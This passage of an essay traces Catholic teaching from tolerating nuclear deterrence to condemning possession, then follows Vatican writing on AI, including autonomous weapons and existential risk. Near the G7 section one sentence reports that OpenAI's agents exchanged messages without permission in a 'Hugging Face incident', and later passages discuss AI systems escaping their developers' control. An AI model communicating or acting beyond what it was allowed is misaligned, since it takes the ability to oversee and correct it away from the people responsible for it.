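This followed from the third condition of 1983, that a new system had to make disarmament more likely. The National Conference of Catholic Bishops' *Excerpts from Report on the Challenge of Peace and Policy Developments 1983-1988* (1988) shows the committee applying similar reasoning to other inventions. The committee approved of electronic locks that stop anyone from arming a warhead without a code, because they gave people more control. Missiles with several warheads each had made the balance less stable, since one missile could now destroy several of the enemy's on the ground. Better communications could help by preventing a war or do harm by making one easier to fight.

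People on both sides were dissatisfied. Pax Christi USA, whose members included more than sixty bishops, wanted deterrence condemned outright. Archbishop Joseph Ryan, who was responsible for Catholics in the armed forces, argued that there would have been no missile treaty if the government had accepted the nuclear freeze the bishops recommended in 1983. He also wanted them to rewrite the whole section on missile defence, because he thought it relied on disputed and politicised science.

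Ryan's first point is a fair challenge to the bishops' 1983 judgement, since the Soviet Union agreed to the treaty only after NATO had begun deploying the missiles it was meant to remove. The Pax Christi objection is more serious. The bishops had never said how much disarmament was enough, so one treaty covering a small part of the arsenals could count as progress and justify their continued acceptance of deterrence. That acceptance lasted until the Cold War was over, and in 1998 a group of 75 U.S. Catholic bishops reviewed the conditions and withdrew it.

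## 1991 to 2022: from tolerating deterrence to condemning possession

The 75 bishops of 1998 did not speak for their conference, but the Holy See's diplomats had turned against deterrence several years earlier. In October 1993, Archbishop Renato Martino told the UN's disarmament committee that the most dangerous assumption left over from the Cold War was that nations needed nuclear deterrence to be secure (*Statement By H.E. Arch. Renato R. Martino on General debate*).

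John Paul II had accepted deterrence as a step towards disarmament. Martino's main objection was that deterrence "prevents genuine nuclear disarmament". A government that thinks its survival depends on its warheads will replace them as they age, and will bargain away only those it can spare. Martino welcomed the deep cuts both sides had already made and the pause in nuclear testing, but said that reductions were not enough. If he was right, faster cuts would not have justified deterrence on John Paul's terms, because governments would still have believed they needed the remaining weapons.

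### Broken promises and Benedict XVI's message

The Holy See measured progress mainly against the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which came into force in 1970. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised in return to negotiate disarmament in good faith. Like the American bishops' third condition, the treaty set no deadline for disarmament.

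In 1995 the treaty's members extended it indefinitely. Migliore (2005), in *Statement by H.E. Archbishop Celestino Migliore*, reminded them that the nuclear powers had promised at the time to ban all nuclear tests by 1996, to conclude negotiations early on a ban on producing material for bombs, and to work systematically to eliminate the weapons. In 2000 all the members had given an "unequivocal undertaking" to eliminate them, with a programme of 13 steps. Governments had finished the text of the test ban in 1996, but by 2005 it had not come into force, and there was no treaty on bomb material. Migliore concluded that it was time to re-examine the whole strategy of deterrence, which the Holy See had never accepted as a permanent measure.

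Other Vatican statements of these years were harsher. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that states had a duty both to start and to complete negotiations on nuclear disarmament. Martino (1997), in *Vatican Speech to the First Committee*, used the opinion to argue that states clinging to deterrence were defying the world's highest legal authority, and he called nuclear weapons the "ultimate evil". He also said that they "deserve condemnation", words the Holy See repeated at the UN in 1998 and 1999. In October 2002 the Holy See (2002) rejected as morally unacceptable any military doctrine that treated the weapons as permanent. These statements were numerous, though as diplomatic statements they carry little doctrinal weight.

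In his World Day of Peace message for 2006, reprinted in *Nuclear Deterrence* (Nebel and Reichberg 2015), Benedict XVI called the view that nuclear arms make a country secure "not only baneful but also completely fallacious", because a nuclear war would have only victims. He asked all governments that had or planned to get nuclear weapons, including those that had them secretly, to change course and disarm together. He said the money saved could go to development, especially for the poor.

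A defender of deterrence could say that Benedict had missed the point, because governments that rely on it don't usually claim that anyone would win a nuclear war. They claim that each side stays at peace because it knows it would lose. Benedict's word "fallacious" is a practical judgement about whether the weapons work, which people can dispute on the evidence. He did not say that having them was immoral in itself.

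In a 2010 talk at Georgetown University, quoted in *From Nuclear Deterrence to Disarmament* (Powers, 2015), Migliore said that the Cold War conditions behind the Church's "limited toleration" of deterrence "no longer apply". The following year, Chullikatt (2011), in *The Nuclear Question*, told Catholics in Kansas City that nations were spending $100 billion a year on their arsenals, and that spending hundreds of billions more would be "nothing short of sinful". He added that the Church had accepted deterrence only to prevent nuclear attack, never to protect a state's economic interests or deter other kinds of threat. In 2013, Archbishop Dominique Mamberti told the UN that the time for accepting deterrence had long passed. By then the Vatican's diplomats had withdrawn the toleration, though no pope had yet done so in his own name.

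### The Vienna paper of 2014

Austria hosted a conference on the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons in December 2014, after earlier ones in Norway and Mexico. The organisers wanted governments to consider what a nuclear explosion does to people before discussing strategy. Francis (2014) wrote to the conference that the threat of mutual destruction could not be the basis for peaceful coexistence. The Holy See also circulated a study paper, *Nuclear Disarmament: Time for Abolition*. According to Powers, a specialist in Catholic peacebuilding, senior Vatican officials approved the paper, but it was "akin to a white paper" and less authoritative than the Vatican's formal statements.

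The paper's central argument concerned John Paul's requirement that deterrence lead to disarmament: "This condition has not been fulfilled — far from it." It pointed out that the latest treaty between the United States and Russia, signed in 2010, had fallen well short of expectations. Both countries still had many more missiles than strategists had thought necessary for stable deterrence even at the height of the Cold War, and they were spending enormous sums modernising them.

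"Far from it" is open to challenge. The Pontifical Academy had counted some 50,000 nuclear weapons in 1982, and Chullikatt put the number at 20,000 in 2011. America's *From Deterrence to Abolition; Vatican Revises Stance on Weapons* mentions officials at Vienna who pointed to these reductions, and a Vatican official who said more cautiously that the superpowers had not met the condition, "at least not fully". The reductions support the critics, but John Paul's condition concerned what deterrence was for, and on that point the modernisation programmes support the Vatican. A government can halve its stockpile without intending to give up the rest, and one that orders missiles designed to last for decades presumably expects to keep them that long.

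The drafters also thought that deterrence had become more dangerous. More states had nuclear weapons, terrorists might get hold of them, and accidents and false alarms had several times nearly caused an unintended war. They also objected that some states were allowed to have the weapons and others were not. In *Statement by the Holy See at the Vienna Conference*, Tomasi (2014) asked why some states could be secure only with a particular kind of weapon while the others had to do without it. The states without the weapons had accepted the inequality as temporary, so they had reason to complain if it became permanent, even if an unfair arrangement was the safest one available.

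On intention, the paper argues that armed forces are always preparing to use a nuclear deterrent, contrary to the common claim that it sits idle unless someone attacks. They draw up targeting plans, run drills, check that missiles are ready and screen out operators whose consciences might stop them from firing. This is close to the argument of Finnis, Boyle and Grisez, and it raises a difficulty for John Paul's permission of deterrence in 1982. That permission could have been right if deterrence is wrong because governments failed to disarm, but it was a mistake if deterrence is wrong because it involves readiness for mass killing.

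The Holy See never said that John Paul had been mistaken. The drafters conceded that, by "a narrow casuistry", possession might not be evil in itself, but thought it came very close, since the weapons deter only by threatening to kill masses of people. In the same paper they called for people to affirm "the immorality of their possession". Gregory Reichberg, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, notes in his essay in the collection he edited with Nebel that the Holy See explained the change by new circumstances. He also defends the stronger argument that deterrence cannot be judged apart from the use it threatens.

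The paper's weakest section disputes the claim that deterrence keeps the peace. It lists wars and terrorist attacks that nuclear weapons did not prevent, and cites revisionist historians who think Japan surrendered in 1945 because the Soviet Union entered the war. But a deterrent can fail to stop terrorists and still stop a nuclear attack, and the moral case against the weapons doesn't depend on a disputed theory about why Japan surrendered.

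### An illustration of temporary and permanent risk

A calculation with invented figures can illustrate the argument from changed circumstances. Suppose that keeping nuclear arsenals carries a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year. The chance of getting through 50 years safely is then 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 0.61, so the chance of a catastrophe in that time is about 39 per cent. Now suppose instead that governments disarm steadily and the yearly chance halves every ten years.

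| Years | Chance of catastrophe if the yearly risk stays at 1% | Chance if the yearly risk halves every ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10% | 10% |
| 20 | 18% | 14% |
| 50 | 39% | 18% |
| 100 | 63% | 18% |

For the first ten years the two policies are equally dangerous. After that, the risk levels off under the second policy, while under the first a catastrophe becomes almost certain given enough time. John Paul knew in 1982 that deterrence carried a "real danger of explosion". Someone could accept that danger for a decade in order to get rid of the weapons, and reject it as a permanent arrangement, without changing any moral principle.

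Nobody knows the real yearly chance, which surely rises in a crisis and falls afterwards. The illustration also leaves out the wars that deterrence may prevent. Michael Quinlan, a Catholic civil servant who helped to shape British nuclear policy, argued in *Thinking About Nuclear Weapons* (2009) that nobody can disinvent the bomb, so a serious war between advanced states could turn nuclear even if they had no warheads at the start. If abolition made such wars more likely, its risks would compound too. The arithmetic is therefore an argument against permanent deterrence only if a safer alternative exists. The Holy See has said more about why the world needs such an alternative than about how it would work.

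### Francis's address of 10 November 2017

Francis condemned the possession of nuclear weapons at a Vatican symposium on disarmament. Eleven Nobel Peace Prize winners took part, and the Holy See's *Audience with the participants in the International Symposium on Disarmament* (2017) also lists diplomats from the United States, Russia and Iran. By then, North Korea and the United States had been exchanging nuclear threats for months.

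In *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the International Symposium*, Francis (2017) said that the cost of the arms race pushed education, health care, ecological projects and the fight against poverty into second place. Any use of nuclear weapons, he said, would have catastrophic effects on people and the environment. Since a warhead might also explode by accident, through "error of any kind", he said that threatening to use the weapons was "to be firmly condemned", and so was "their very possession". He explained that they serve a mentality of fear that affects the whole human race, and create only a false sense of security.

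The appeal to accident was important because it applied directly to possession. Using a weapon or threatening to use it requires a decision, which a moral rule can forbid, but an accident requires only that the weapon exists. Even a state that has the best intentions and never threatens anyone exposes people to that risk for as long as it has a warhead. John XXIII had treated the chance of an accidental war as a reason to disarm quickly, and Francis made accident part of his reason for condemning possession.

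The strength of this reason depends on what counts as an accident. If Francis meant only a warhead exploding in its bunker, the disaster would be terrible but local, and engineers can make it very unlikely with locks and safer explosives. "Error of any kind" seems broader, and could include an officer mistaking a flock of birds for incoming missiles. Such an error could start a war and endanger everyone. The 2014 paper had listed false alarms among the failures of deterrence.

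Francis did not say how small a risk of accident a government could accept, but his condemnation rests on more than that risk. He also thought that nuclear weapons provided no real security to set against the danger, and that they worked through intimidation. The risk of accident alone would also count against a dam above a city, but a dam supplies water, and its builders don't need anyone to fear that it will burst. A critic who believes that deterrence does provide security will find the appeal to accident much less persuasive.

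Much of the rest of the address was about what should replace deterrence. Francis praised the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and hoped their testimony would warn later generations. He worried that nuclear technology was spreading, partly through digital communications. He called a world without deadly weapons a "utopia" that people could achieve, and quoted John XXIII's warning that disarmament would fail unless it reached people's souls. He did not mention John Paul's 1982 message or explain how his own judgement related to it.

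### The ban treaty and gradual disarmament

Francis also praised the "historic vote" at the United Nations on 7 July 2017, when 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW). The treaty forbids its members to develop, test, make, acquire, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. Francis thought it filled a gap in the law, since treaties already banned chemical and biological weapons, landmines and cluster bombs. According to *Papal Condemnation of Nuclear Deterrence and What Is Next* (Powers, 2018), the Holy See ratified the treaty on 20 September, the first day it was open for signature.

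The Holy See had also helped to write the treaty. Powers reports that its negotiators got a reference to the "ethical imperative" of disarmament into the preamble, over the objections of lawyers who wanted no moral language there. The negotiators supported wording on the waste of economic and human resources. They also suggested removing the word "any" from passages on the consequences and legality of using nuclear weapons, to allow for different weapons and different uses. That suggestion is hard to reconcile with the 2014 paper, which said that use was "absolutely prohibited". The negotiators may have been thinking of cases that the American bishops had not ruled out in 1983, such as a single retaliatory strike on a remote missile silo.

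Although it holds that possession is immoral, the Church has not asked every nuclear power to disarm at once, whatever its rivals do. Benedict wanted disarmament to be "progressive and concerted", and Powers said that the 2014 paper did not call for immediate unilateral disarmament. A nuclear power is like a man who inherits a block of flats and finds that his father stored dynamite in the cellar. He may not keep it there, but he shouldn't move it in a hurry, and he may take a month if experts need that long to remove it safely. It would be wrong for him to keep putting off the removal and buy more dynamite in the meantime.

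The comparison works if possession is wrong because it is dangerous. It doesn't work for the intention to kill, because nobody can give that up gradually. Grisez thought that a government had to renounce such an intention immediately, even if dismantling the missiles took longer. The TPNW similarly lets a nuclear-armed state join before it has disarmed, but the state must take its weapons out of operation immediately and then destroy them by a deadline, which the members later set at ten years. A government that did this would still possess warheads for a time, and its rivals might still fear them, but it would immediately stop threatening to use them and would no longer rely on a plan to fire them.

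Nuclear-armed states are more likely to disarm through agreed reductions, but Powers sees a moral problem with this approach that the Church has hardly discussed. A very small arsenal, like France's in the 1980s, is useful mainly for threatening cities, so governments could become more dependent on an immoral threat just as they came close to abolition. The last few weapons would also be more valuable, since a state that secretly kept ten would have great power over neighbours with none.

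### Catholics in nuclear forces

Powers also asked what Catholic soldiers, politicians and voters in nuclear-armed states should do now, but did not answer the question. Francis gave them no instructions in his address. The American bishops' rule about refusing orders to kill civilians applies when an attack is ordered, but a condemnation of possession also affects what a submarine officer does on an ordinary patrol and how a member of parliament votes on the defence budget.

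Catholic moral theology distinguishes between formal and material cooperation in wrongdoing. Formal cooperation, in which the helper shares the wrongdoer's intention, is always wrong. Material cooperation, in which he contributes without sharing that intention, can be justified by a sufficiently serious reason, and more easily if his contribution is remote. A guard who keeps thieves away from a warhead is probably cooperating only materially. He protects people from a danger that would exist without him, and might reasonably think the world is safer if he stays in his job. The case is harder for the officer who would turn the launch key, because the deterrent depends on his willingness to turn it.

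He may not be able to stay and quietly resolve to refuse, because the screening described in the 2014 paper is meant to find people like him. He will probably lose his post if he admits that he would not fire on a city, and he would have to deceive his superiors to hide it. The most defensible advice is probably to ask for other duties, though a Catholic who thinks his country targets only military forces could come to a different conclusion.

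Catholic scholars have continued to study the question. Carole Sargent of Georgetown University and Drew Christiansen, a Jesuit who had served in the Holy See's delegation at the treaty negotiations, edited two books on the condemnation. *A World Free from Nuclear Weapons* (2020) grew out of the symposium. *Forbidden* (2023) discusses how Catholics should "receive" the teaching, a theological term for taking it into their own thought and practice. In January 2022 John Wester, the Archbishop of Santa Fe, published a pastoral letter calling for a public conversation about disarmament. His archdiocese includes the nuclear laboratories at Los Alamos and Sandia, but neither he nor the Vatican has told Catholics in general to leave nuclear work.

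### Japan, the Catechism and *Fratelli Tutti*

Francis visited Nagasaki and Hiroshima on 24 November 2019. In Nagasaki he said that peace was incompatible with the fear of mutual destruction, and that the money spent on weapons was an affront to heaven while millions of children lived in inhumane conditions. He also warned that governments were dismantling arms control. The United States had withdrawn that August from the missile treaty Reagan and Gorbachev signed in 1987. In Hiroshima, Francis said that using atomic energy for war was immoral and repeated his 2017 statement that possessing nuclear weapons was immoral too, adding that "we will be judged on this."

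On the flight home he told reporters that this teaching should go into the Catechism, the Church's official summary of its beliefs. He said it should cover possession as well as use, because an accident or a ruler's madness could destroy humanity. He could have ordered the change himself, as he did for the paragraph on the death penalty in 2018, but he never did. When he died in April 2025, the Catechism still said only that accumulating arms as a deterrent raised "strong moral reservations".

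In October 2020 Francis published *Fratelli Tutti*, an encyclical on human fraternity. In paragraph 258 he wrote that people could no longer think of war as a solution, because its risks would probably always outweigh its supposed benefits. He argued that nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, along with newer technologies, had given war an "uncontrollable" destructive power over innocent civilians, and that it was now very difficult to invoke the old criteria for a just war. He wrote in a footnote that Augustine had forged a concept of just war that "we no longer uphold in our own day".

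Francis seems to have thought that the just war criteria were still valid but that hardly any modern war could meet them, though some readers took this passage to mean that he had given up the just war tradition. In the same paragraph he acknowledged the Catechism's teaching on legitimate defence, and complained that governments interpret it too broadly. His argument also rests on proportionality, which is one of the just war criteria. In paragraph 260 he quoted John XXIII's sentence on war and justice in the looser translation, "no longer makes sense".

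In paragraph 262 Francis doubted that nuclear deterrence was any answer to terrorism, cyberattacks or poverty. He said the effects of nuclear weapons could not be contained in time or space, called their total elimination "a moral and humanitarian imperative", and proposed putting money spent on weapons into a world fund against hunger. He did not repeat that possession is immoral. An encyclical ranks above a speech, so this was his best opportunity to settle how binding the condemnation was, but he used milder language than he had in Hiroshima.

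Powers considers the condemnation a prudential judgement. He thinks Francis applied John Paul's conditions, found that governments were no longer meeting them, and therefore condemned possession. Powers admits that no earlier pope had done so explicitly, but thinks the Vatican had held this position in substance since the Cold War ended. On this view, a Catholic could disagree with Francis about the facts, for example by believing that a firm deterrent would bring Russia back to negotiations.

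The words Francis used in Hiroshima can support a stronger reading. He called possession immoral without mentioning conditions, and he wanted the teaching in the Catechism, which does not usually assess current diplomacy. But the Catechism's revised paragraph on the death penalty also refers to changed circumstances, including better prisons, so a place there would not have settled the matter. By the rule in the *Compendium*, repetition adds weight to a teaching, and the Holy See has repeated the condemnation. CBCEW's *Holy See expresses ‘deep concern’ over growth in nuclear rhetoric* describes it as a distinctive feature of Vatican diplomacy. The condemnation is best understood as a serious and settled papal judgement that still depends partly on facts. If the nuclear powers began to disarm on a fixed timetable, a later pope could tolerate their remaining weapons without contradicting Francis.

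### The objection from Ukraine

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and within days President Putin put his nuclear forces on alert. In 1994 Ukraine had agreed to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain had promised to respect its borders. The political scientist John Mearsheimer had argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 1993 that Ukraine should keep a nuclear deterrent against Russia. The invasion seemed to many people to prove him right. The war also seemed to show that deterrence works, since NATO armed Ukraine but did not send troops to fight a nuclear power, and Russia did not attack the NATO countries that supplied the arms.

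This is a serious objection to the claim that nuclear weapons give only a false sense of security. They probably made Russia safer from NATO, and NATO members safer from Russia. Ukraine's own case is less clear, because Moscow held the codes for the warheads, and Ukraine would have needed time and money to gain full control of them, under pressure from both Russia and the West. The war also supports some of what the Vatican had said. Russia used its arsenal as cover for an attack on a neighbour, which is not the defensive purpose John Paul had in mind, and every threat from Moscow raised the chance of a mistake.

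Archbishop Paul Gallagher, the Vatican's foreign minister, read out Francis's reply in Vienna on 21 June 2022, at the first meeting of the TPNW's members. In the Holy See's *Message of the Holy Father on the occasion of the First Meeting* (2022), Francis granted that a call for disarmament might seem paradoxical during a war, and repeated that the use and the mere possession of nuclear weapons were immoral. That September he told reporters that Ukraine had a right to defend itself. He therefore held that a country may fight an invader but may not rely on nuclear weapons to deter one. This position is consistent but demanding for a small country with a nuclear-armed neighbour, which would have to trust in allies and treaties of the kind that had just failed Ukraine.

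The TPNW has not changed this so far, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it. The United States, Britain and France said in July 2017 that they never intended to join. NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* reports that other opponents think it divides governments and could undermine the NPT. Supporters hope it will gradually make nuclear weapons shameful, as earlier treaties did with landmines. The treaty had 75 members and 26 further signatories when its first review conference opened in New York on 30 November 2026, according to UA.News' *First conference to review nuclear weapons ban treaty opens at UN* (2026). More than 12,000 warheads remained. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons had expired in February, leaving those arsenals without binding limits for the first time since 1972. VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first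 TPNW Review Conference* reports that delegates also worried about a newer source of error, artificial intelligence in nuclear command systems.

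## 2019 to early 2025: nuclear language enters Vatican texts on AI

The Vatican under Francis took up AI in the same years that it hardened its position on nuclear weapons, but it almost never connected the two subjects until the end of 2023. Its early concerns about AI were jobs, inequality and false information.

### The conferences of 2019 and the Rome Call

The Pontifical Academy of Sciences, which had advised John Paul II on nuclear war, held a workshop on AI in late 2016. The *Final Statement of the Workshop* (2016) described AI as part of a long trend towards automation that "may ultimately challenge the place of humans in society", which could mean anything from unemployment to extinction.

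In May 2019 the Academy and its sister academy for the social sciences held a two-day conference on robotics, AI and humanity, which Gomes announced in *Vatican conference on robotics and artificial intelligence* (2019). The concept note, posted by FIAMC, the international federation of Catholic doctors' associations, listed medicine, employment, transport, manufacturing, agriculture and, last, armed conflict as fields that AI was changing. Angela Kane, a speaker from a disarmament institute in Vienna, called for regulation of AI in several fields, including rules against autonomous weapons, according to VCDNP's *Robotics, AI, and Humanity* (2019).

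Francis spoke that September to a second conference, on the common good in the digital age. Francis (2019), in *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to the Participants in the Seminar*, gave two examples of what worried him: robots that could put thousands of people out of work, and false data that could poison public debate. He used the phrase "great danger for the whole of humanity" for the technocratic paradigm, his name for the habit of treating technical progress as unlimited and efficiency as the measure of everything. He said that if technology became an enemy of the common good, the result would be a kind of barbarism in which the strongest ruled.

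People have since read more into these events than Francis said in his September 2019 address. In September 2026 Reuters wrote, in a report carried by the Cyprus Mail, that the Vatican had warned of an AI apocalypse years before the American companies did, and that Francis had told one of the 2019 conferences that AI misinformation could spark a world war. The closest he came in the September address was to warn that false data could endanger the institutions that keep civil peace, which is a serious warning about politics but not about the end of the world.

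In February 2020 the Vatican joined Microsoft, IBM, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organisation and the Italian government in backing the *Rome Call for AI Ethics*, which set out six principles: transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. The sponsors had everyday software in mind. For example, a bank whose program turns down a loan should be able to tell the applicant why.

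The Call supports using AI to help maintain international peace, but does not mention weapons or human survival. It comes closest to discussing survival when it expresses the hope that technologies which "behave like rational actors but are in no way human" will support people and not gradually replace them. Its requirements that systems work reliably and securely would matter a good deal for a system that might escape its developers, but each gets only a single line, and an autonomous weapon could meet both.

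### The peace message for 2024

Francis's message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024 was titled *Artificial Intelligence and Peace* (Francis, 2023). Near the beginning, he wrote that science and technology were giving people a vast range of options, "including some that may pose a risk to our survival". He was writing about technology in general and did not say which options he meant.

His footnote cites paragraph 104 of *Laudato Si'*, his 2015 encyclical on the environment. That paragraph lists nuclear energy, biotechnology and information technology among the abilities that give people tremendous power, and its first example of the misuse of that power is the atomic bombs of 1945. The sentence about survival therefore refers to the nuclear precedent only through its footnote.

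Most of the message is about discrimination, surveillance, employment and weapons. When Francis warned of "losing control over ourselves", he was thinking of people who try to overcome every human limit through technology and end up under a "technological dictatorship". He expected human beings to keep determining, or at least enabling, the purpose of what machines do, but researchers who worry about losing control of AI doubt that they will.

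The message's most practical proposal was a binding international treaty on the development and use of AI "in its many forms". The treaty would cover much more than weapons, and international organisations would help to apply and enforce it. John XXIII had argued for common rules because nuclear war threatened everyone. Francis argued mainly from the global scale of AI, and he wanted the treaty to encourage good practices as well as prevent harmful ones. Cardinal Michael Czerny, who presented the message to the press, said that AI was acceptable, "like any other product of human ingenuity", if it served the common good and protected human dignity and rights, according to USCCB's *AI must serve human potential, not compete against it, pope says* (2023).

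### The G7 address

Francis openly compared AI with nuclear energy on 14 June 2024, when he addressed the G7 leaders in southern Italy. He read only part of his text aloud, according to USCCB's *World needs urgent political action to guide AI, pope tells G7* (2024). The full version is in the Vatican's *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (2024).

He began from the idea that AI is "above all else a tool", whose benefit or harm depends on its use. Our ancestors, he said, used flint knives both to cut hides and to kill each other. People could use the fusion of atoms, which powers the sun and the hydrogen bomb, to produce clean energy or "to reduce our planet to a pile of ashes". But he called AI "a still more complex tool", almost one of its own kind. A knife is under the control of the person holding it, while an AI system can adapt to its task and, if people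 design it that way, make choices independently of its user.

A little later, he wrote that the good use of advanced AI "will not be fully under the control of either the users or the programmers", especially since AI programs would very probably soon communicate directly with each other to improve their performance. Two years later, OpenAI's agents exchanged messages without permission in the Hugging Face incident.

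Francis compared AI with fusion in how far people can control it. He did not claim that AI could burn the planet, and a more complex tool is not necessarily more dangerous. But by his reasoning, AI is harder to govern than a hydrogen bomb in one respect, because it can choose a way of reaching its goal that nobody thought of. A bomb cannot do this, though it may go off by accident, as he had warned in 2017.

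Francis did not pursue this, and went on to discuss programs that help judges decide which prisoners may serve their sentences at home, and students who let AI write their papers. He also warned that taking away people's ability to make decisions about their own lives would condemn humanity to "a future without hope". That could count as an existential risk even if nobody died. But he seems to have been thinking of people who hand over their decisions voluntarily, and a judge who relies too much on a program can stop using it.

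### Autonomous weapons, in Hiroshima and Geneva

In the same address Francis asked governments to reconsider the development and use of lethal autonomous weapons and "ultimately ban their use", saying that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. The following month he repeated the request in a message to a conference on AI ethics in Hiroshima. The Pontifical Academy for Life helped organise it, and more than 150 people from 13 countries attended, according to uCatholic's *Pope Francis Advocates for AI Ethics, Calls for Ban on Autonomous Weapons*. Francis stressed the symbolism of meeting at the site of the atomic bombing. National Catholic Register's *Pope Francis Tells AI Leaders* quotes Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, calling the city "a compelling backdrop" for an effort to make technology serve everyone.

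The choice of Hiroshima invited people to compare AI with the bomb, but Francis asked there for a ban on weapons that pick their own targets, and the case against those weapons is quite different from the case against nuclear ones. Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, the Holy See's observer at the UN in Geneva, made the case against autonomous weapons to the governments discussing them in August 2024. In his statement, reproduced in Catholic News World's *Vatican's UN Observer, Archbishop Balestrero, Calls for a Ban on Lethal A.I* (2024), he borrowed the G7 address's point that a machine can choose between options but only a person can decide, because a decision also takes account of values and duties. He asked the delegates to keep human dignity at the centre of their discussions.

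On this view, a drone that selects and kills one enemy soldier, and harms no civilians, is as wrong in principle as one that kills a thousand people. This argument is useful against people who think better software will solve the problem, because it does not depend on how often the drone makes mistakes. But an argument that works equally well for one death cannot show that AI endangers humanity. It would also miss some large disasters in which no machine selects anyone to kill, such as thousands of people freezing to death because the software running a country's electricity grid failed in midwinter.

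Francis wanted governments to ban the use of autonomous weapons but only to "reconsider" developing them. The popes had taken a similar approach to nuclear weapons, setting limits on their use long before Francis condemned possessing them.

### *Antiqua et Nova* on existential risk

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* is a long note on AI and human intelligence from the departments responsible for doctrine and for culture and education. Francis approved it on 14 January 2025, and the departments issued it two weeks later. In a paper also titled *Antiqua et nova*, Filipović describes the note as a summary of what popes and Vatican officials had already said about AI, which helps explain why so much of it is quotation. Paragraphs 98 to 103, on war, contain the note's only discussion of existential risk by name.

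*Antiqua et Nova* argues that autonomous weapons make war easier to wage, so governments may stop treating it as a last resort and a destabilising arms race may follow. It repeats Francis's call for a ban, then says in paragraph 101 that it is "a small step" from machines that can kill with precision on their own to machines capable of large-scale destruction. For this reason, it says, some AI researchers fear that such technology poses an "existential risk", because it could act in ways that threaten the survival of whole regions "or even of humanity itself". *Antiqua et Nova* only reports this fear, but it then gives its own judgement that the danger "demands serious attention".

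It is a small step from autonomous weapons to a massacre. If a drone can find and kill one person, a factory can make a hundred thousand of them, enough to kill a city's population. The step to extinction is much larger, since even a huge swarm would run out of fuel and ammunition. Many of the researchers who fear extinction also base their argument on loss of control, not on weapons. *Antiqua et Nova* takes their conclusion seriously but attaches it to an argument about weapons.

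They also conflated two very different harms. The loss of a whole region would be a catastrophe of the kind the Council condemned in 1965, but it would not in itself be an existential risk.

Paragraph 102 treats the danger that had demanded serious attention as one of the "theoretical risks" that "deserve attention", and says the "more immediate and pressing concern" is that malicious people will misuse AI. In support, it cites the passage in Francis's peace message about terrorists getting hold of sophisticated weapons. Its argument is that AI's future abilities are unpredictable, while history shows clearly enough what people do with power.

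*Antiqua et Nova* contrasts misuse with theoretical risks, which leaves out misuse that is itself an existential risk, such as a terrorist using AI to design a pathogen deadly enough to threaten everyone. It also overlooks harm that nobody intends. It calls AI an extension of human power, "like any tool", although seven months earlier Francis had told the G7 that AI was almost in a class of its own because its users and programmers would not fully control it.

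The section ends by demanding "a clear stand" against every application of technology that "inherently" threatens human life and dignity. A nuclear warhead fits that description, and so, in the Vatican's view, does an autonomous weapon. A general-purpose AI system probably does not, even if it might one day escape control, because it can also help a doctor find a tumour. For military AI in general, the text asks for the highest level of ethical scrutiny rather than a ban.

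### Where the phrases came from

Paragraphs 98 to 103 bring in the nuclear precedent through quotations, without using the word "nuclear". They also quote some phrases that sound as if they refer to nuclear weapons but do not. Besides *Gaudium et Spes*, *Fratelli Tutti* and *Laudato Si'*, they draw on a prayer that John Paul II said with the world's bishops in October 2000 and on *Caritas in Veritate*, Benedict XVI's 2009 encyclical on economic development.

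| Words in *Antiqua et Nova* | Source | Subject in the source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "an entirely new attitude" (101) | *Gaudium et Spes* 80 | War with modern scientific weapons, which could almost wipe out both sides |
| "an uncontrollable destructive power" (101) | *Fratelli Tutti* 258 | War with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and newer technologies |
| A garden or "a pile of rubble" (103) | John Paul II's prayer of 2000 | Human power in general, including power over the origins of life |
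| "decadence and mutual destruction" (103) | *Laudato Si'* 79 | How people use their freedom in an evolving universe |
| "self-destruction" (103) | *Caritas in Veritate* 51 | The Church's duty to protect creation and human life |

Only the first two phrases come from passages about weapons of mass destruction. The others support the general point that people can use their power to ruin themselves, but not any rule about weapons.

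*Antiqua et Nova* quotes *Gaudium et Spes* for the idea that a new technology can make old ways of thinking about war inadequate. It leaves out the Council's next step, which was to declare the destruction of whole cities a crime. The quotation instead closes the paragraph, and the document then turns to misuse. The quotation is also limited to the ethics of war, since the bishops wanted a fresh evaluation of war rather than technology. It would not cover a company that lost control of an AI system in peacetime.

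In *Fratelli Tutti*, Francis doubted the old just war criteria because modern weapons have an "uncontrollable" effect on civilians. *Antiqua et Nova* repeats the word but not his conclusion. Two paragraphs earlier, it relies on one of those criteria, last resort, to argue against autonomous weapons. Applied to AI, "uncontrollable" has an obvious second meaning, a machine that people cannot control, but the document does not use the word in that sense.

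These paragraphs also omit Francis's condemnation of possessing nuclear weapons and his warning about accidental detonation. Both concern a danger that exists before anyone decides to attack, so they are closer to the risk of losing control of AI than anything the drafters quoted.

### Artificial general intelligence and control

Elsewhere, the Vatican note discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI) without connecting it to existential risk. Paragraph 9 defines AGI as a single system able to perform any task within the scope of human intelligence. It says that some people think AGI could become superintelligent, while others fear that such possibilities, "even if hypothetical", could one day "eclipse the human person". A footnote explains these views as transhumanism and posthumanism, movements that hope to overcome human biology or expect technology to change human beings beyond recognition,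 and objects that both undervalue the body. Neither the paragraph nor the footnote mentions that some researchers fear AGI because it might kill people.

Another footnote adds that even an AGI that seemed truly intelligent "would still remain functional in nature", meaning that it would carry out tasks without understanding as a person does. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that such a system would be safe. Chess programs beat grandmasters without understanding chess as they do.

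*Antiqua et Nova* mentions AGI again in paragraph 104, at the start of a section on people's relationship with God. It notes the optimism of some scientists and futurists about AGI, then warns against idolatry, since people who have lost their faith may look to AI for meaning and end up worshipping something they made.

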